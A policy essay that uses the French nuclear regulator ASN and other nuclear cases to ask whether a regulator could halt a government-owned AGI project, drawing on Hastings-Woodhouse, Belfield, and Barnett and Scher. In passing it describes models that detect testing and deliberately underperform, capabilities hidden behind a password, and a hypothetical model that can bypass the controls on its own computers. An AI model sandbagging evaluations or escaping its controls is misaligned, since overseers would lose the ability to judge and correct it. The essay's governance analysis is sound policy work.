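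| TVA's reactors, from 1985 | Better management before any restart | Years of output | NRC | Consent to restart |
| Los Alamos plutonium building, from 2009 | A much smaller release in an earthquake | Expensive upgrades | Energy Department, mostly | None, since the board can only recommend |
| Access to US weapons sites, 2018–19 | Free access for the board | Little money | The board, after 19 months | Act of Congress |

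Regulators were most effective when an operator needed their consent to start or restart. Each week without that consent cost the operator money, which gave EDF good reason to strengthen its embankment quickly, while the Energy Department had no such reason at Los Alamos.

Governments did best when they changed the rules or used an existing exception. No minister in these cases openly overruled a stop order. A minister who did so would take the blame for any accident, whereas a waiver or a reorganisation attracts much less attention.

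These ten cases support only limited conclusions, partly because they are the ones that became public. If a regulator dropped a demand because a ministry privately asked it to, the case would not appear in the table. The stakes were also moderate, and nobody knows what would happen if ASN tried to close half of EDF's reactors in January.

### The argument for the precedent

Anyone who uses ASN as a model for AI has to accept four claims:

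1. ASN constrained firms that the state owned.
2. It could do so because of features that others can copy: the power to stop an operation, leaders whom ministers cannot easily dismiss, access to independent experts, and published decisions.
3. A legislature can give an AI regulator those features.
4. Conditions in AI do not defeat them.

The Tricastin case alone shows that ASN constrained EDF, which objected to the order but obeyed it. ASN relied on article L. 593-20 of the environment code, which lets it order whatever measures a threat requires. It gave EDF five working days to propose how to keep the reactors safe once they had stopped. ASN also informed the public of the problem's seriousness by reclassifying it at level 2 on the seven-level international scale of nuclear events.

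It is harder to establish why ASN could do this, because it had all these features at once. The American weapons board helps separate them. It has expert members, its own engineers, access to the sites and the right to publish, but it still could not get the Los Alamos building fixed. The main thing it lacks is the power to stop work, so that power probably explains much of ASN's success. ASN never had secure funding, so funding does not explain its success.

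In the early 1990s, the French regulator still worked under ministers, yet it made EDF replace the faulty lids of its reactor vessels. Legal independence therefore cannot have been necessary every time.

At Tricastin, ASN had an agreed standard, the earthquake specified in EDF's own safety report. EDF could argue about how urgent the danger was, but not about the standard. A legislature can create a regulator faster than it can create a standard like that.

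### Giving an AI regulator the same features

Passing a law that gives a safety regulator its authority is the easy part. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that an act of Congress give authority to a safety board for a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). France and the United States have both passed such laws for nuclear power.

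The timing would be harder for AI. EDF's 58 reactors were already running when parliament made ASN independent in 2006, whereas an AI law might have to bind a government in the middle of a project it considered urgent. The regulator's members would then have to keep their jobs, and legal protection may not be enough to ensure that. In 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner whom the law was supposed to protect.

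A government could also avoid the regulator by calling its project military. France and the United States both oversee their weapons sites less strictly than their power stations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible US national project that might aim for a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world. Such a project would probably get the weaker, military kind of oversight.

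Congress could prevent this by basing the regulator's jurisdiction on what a developer trains, for example on how much computing power the training uses, regardless of who owns the developer or what the model is for. Neither country has accepted an equivalent rule for nuclear weapons.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could also enforce the rules by allowing only developers that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This might work well against a private company but would do little against a national project, because the government that owned the project would also decide who got the chips.

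### Standards, evidence and inspection

Nuclear regulators have numbers to work with. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of the NRC's goal that large core meltdowns should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. AI developers have not agreed even on how often to test. By her account, in 2025 OpenAI planned to test for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective computing power doubled. Anthropic planned to do so each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. (Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.)

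A regulator can manage without an agreed number if the operator has to prove its case, as Areva had to for the Flamanville steel. An AI regulator could likewise demand a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use.

But Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A regulator that insisted on one would have to refuse every such model. She thinks a government project should accept the resulting pauses, but a government that had paid for the project might prefer to change the rule.

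Nuclear regulators also have decades of operating data, which helped EDF identify other reactors with cracks like those found at Civaux. A new AI model has no such history, and its abilities can surprise the people who trained it.

Testers can partly compensate by running a model thousands of times and trying to make it fail, which nobody can do with a reactor core. But unlike steel, some models can detect that they are being tested and may deliberately perform badly, according to evidence cited by Hastings-Woodhouse. Barnett and Scher add that nobody knows how to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. These tests are therefore better evidence of danger when they find a problem than of safety when they find none.

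Nuclear and AI facilities also differ in what inspectors can learn from a physical inspection. Inspectors can measure how far an operator has enriched its uranium. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

This matters most between rival countries. A domestic regulator with powers like ASN's could enter the building, copy the training records and question the staff. It would still depend on records that had not been falsified, as ASN did at Le Creusot, but it would not need to infer everything from the hardware.

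An undeclared site would also be hard to hide. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, more than the four reactors at Tricastin produce together. He describes a proposed check in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be in use for an undeclared run. The check shows the auditor whether a chip is in use, but not what it is computing. These estimates assume that developers will keep needing enormous, concentrated data centres, and Belfield says his proposals would make much less sense if they did not.

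### Speed, expertise and harm before release

ASN took three and a half years to decide on the Flamanville vessel, whereas AI developers release new models within months of each other. The gap could widen if AI systems take over much of the research. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if AI made development thirty times faster, people might have to spend at least thirty times as many hours on oversight to keep up. She proposes a hard limit on how much the project could speed itself up.

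A slow regulator can still be effective if the developer has to wait for it, as Areva did. But this requirement also delays the state that owns the developer, and the state can change the law.

Waiting for the regulator's consent also helps only if the decision comes before the danger. A reactor with no fuel in it cannot melt down, so ASN could safely leave its most important decision until just before start-up. An AI model, however, might do harm before its training is finished, because thieves could copy it, its developers could misuse it, or it could escape their control.

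The obvious solution is to decide earlier. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to approve a model before its main training begins, again before the later stages of training, and again before anyone uses it inside the project. The board would also have to approve each increase in the model's access to data, systems or computing power. ASNR now checks heavy reactor components early for the same reason.

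All this requires experts who do not work for the developer, and it is unclear who counts as an expert on the dangers of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI specialists, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. She would recruit from the government's testing centre, CAISI, and from independent research groups such as METR, partly because a national project might have taken most of the private laboratories' staff.

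France had the same difficulty, and did not move its nuclear safety experts out of the CEA until 2002. The shortage of AI experts therefore looks like a reason to start training people early, not proof that independent oversight is impossible. However, a regulator created next year would have to rely heavily on the developer's own staff.

### Secrecy and international rivalry

A national AI project would probably be secret, at least in part, so its overseers could tell few people what they found. As a partial remedy, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Department's inspector general could investigate the project if it came under that department. The law already requires the department to send the inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year and to publish them within 60 days, leaving out anything that could harm national security.

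Secrecy can also mislead the government itself. Belfield writes that it contributed to false alarms in Cold War America about Soviet leads in bombers and missiles, because too few people could check the evidence. He recommends open argument inside the project, protection for whistleblowers, and strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

The same point applies to claims about how close a rival is. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven the rush to build the bomb. She would separate the people who track rivals from those who build the models, since the builders would have a reason to exaggerate the threat. But even honest analysts could struggle to judge a rival's progress because, as Barnett and Scher point out, the rival could make its models seem weaker than they are, for example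 by hiding their best abilities behind a password.

Rivalry between countries is the most serious difference between AI and civil nuclear power. France lost some electricity from the stop at Tricastin, but no other country gained a lasting advantage over it. A government that expects the first country with AGI to dominate the rest would see a stop order as a threat to national security. Putting all the country's developers into one project would end the race between its own companies, but not the race with other countries.

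The rival might agree to stop too. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that if the United States paused because of a credible danger, it should tell China, offer evidence that China could verify, and try to negotiate a treaty. If the rival really is close and refuses to stop, nobody has a good answer. Barnett and Scher believe safeguards could make a national race somewhat safer, but not acceptably safe, so they favour an international halt.

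In the nuclear cases, rivalry was strongest in weapons work, where governments refused to let outside overseers stop anything. The claim that conditions in AI would not defeat a regulator is therefore plausible for a state-owned company that sells services, but doubtful for a project that the government sees as a race for military advantage.

### Three proposals for government-led projects

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should run such a project. She proposes seven features that would make one safer:

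1. Technical teams report dangers to the project's leaders on a fixed schedule, whenever computing power grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. Staff can also register dissent without giving their names.
2. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run. A longer pause needs approval from more senior people.
3. A board of technical experts has binding authority over major steps.
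4. One team audits the project's safety work, and another estimates the risk of a catastrophe at each stage.
5. A separate office follows rivals' progress and plans for crises such as a stolen model or a threat of war.
6. A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
7. The project decides in advance how much research it will hand over to AI systems, and under what supervision.

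She developed these ideas from semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not say how many people she interviewed or who they were, so readers cannot tell how widely experts support her recommendations.

Her board would be stronger than ASN in some ways. It could refuse a training run before it started, and a supermajority would have to agree before the project moved to the next stage. She modeled the board's membership on that of the weapons board, but rejected the weapons board's purely advisory role. The President could also order a halt, but the board would make the final decision on whether to resume after a pause prompted by staff.

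She does not say what would happen if the President ordered the project to continue or dismissed the members who had voted to stop. Her other model for appointments is the NRC, whose rules had failed to keep Christopher Hanson in office three months before her paper appeared. She acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse the staff's power to halt a run, but thinks that requiring senior approval after about an hour would limit the damage.

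Belfield prefers a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and the AI companies to a purely national or purely private project. He thinks it would be the safest and most peaceful of the three but the hardest to set up. The US government would make most of the decisions after consulting the others. Allies could object and, as a last resort, leave and take their money, chips and specialists with them.

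France has no equivalent of this check on EDF. An ally's threat to leave might discourage reckless plans, but it is a clumsy way to stop one dangerous training run, and an ally that depends on the United States for its defence may not dare to make it.

Belfield also wants regulators eventually to approve the largest training runs in advance, and suggests that an international agency could oversee the partnership. But he describes advance approval as a rule for companies, and does not say whether an American regulator could refuse a run the American government had decided to carry out.

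Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Their paper lists about 400 research questions but does not offer a design for a national project. Several questions concern oversight: how the public could hold the project to account, how to make it keep its commitments, and who should have the authority to abandon the race. They note that the people in power might have to give up that power, but they do not propose a regulator to make them do so.

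### A failed safety test with a rival close behind

Suppose a government owns an AI developer outright. Halfway through the developer's main training run, a test suggests the model can bypass the controls on its own computers. Intelligence analysts think a rival country is three months behind.

Under rules like ASN's, the developer must report the result to the regulator, as EDF reported its weak embankment. If the commissioners think the danger is grave and imminent, they suspend the run at once and inform ministers. If they are less sure, they question the developer first and then order whatever measures the threat requires, including stopping the run.

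Pausing a training run is technically simple, but the partly trained model still exists, and someone could steal it or use it. An order to pause should therefore follow the Tricastin order and give the developer a few days to propose where to store the model and who may have access to it. Training could resume only with the regulator's consent, once the developer had shown that the controls worked.

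No minister could lift either kind of order, because ministers can object only to suspensions that follow a formal notice. The developer could challenge an order in an administrative court. The government could ask parliament to change the law, which might take months if the government lacked a majority and only days if it had a large one.

Whether the government would do so depends largely on how long the stop lasted. Suppose that the repair took ten weeks, as it did at Tricastin, and that the rival kept working at the same pace. The country's lead would shrink from about thirteen weeks to

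13 − 10 = 3 weeks.

A cautious government might accept that. But if the review took three and a half years, as it did for the Flamanville vessel, the rival would finish more than three years ahead, and few governments would leave the law in place that long.

The public would learn of the stop quickly. ASN announced the Tricastin order the next day and published its reasons. At Flamanville, ASN (2017) also published its technical report and its expert committee's opinion while the decision was still a draft. An AI regulator would have to publish less, because a full account of how the model got round its controls could help an attacker. The rival would learn even from a short notice that it had a chance to catch up and that a model like its own might be dangerous.

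An advisory board like the American one could only recommend a stop, assuming its staff had access to the test results. The responsible minister would have 45 days to answer, which is half of the country's lead over its rival, and the run could continue during that time. The minister could then refuse, but would have to explain the final decision to the legislature.

The board could not stop the run, but in an emergency it could go straight to the president. He could stop the run immediately, although he also leads the government that owns the developer. The head of the project could stop it too, as the director of Los Alamos stopped most plutonium work in 2013.

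The board would normally publish its recommendation, but the government would probably classify a report about a dangerous model and a foreign rival, so the public might learn nothing. A few legislators would know that the board had asked for a stop and the minister had refused. They could hold a closed hearing or threaten the project's budget, but the model might be finished before they acted.

The same government might be able to choose which of these systems applied. If France's Prime Minister could classify AI projects as he classifies nuclear sites, he could declare this one a defence installation before the training run began, and the civil regulator would then have no right to see the test result.
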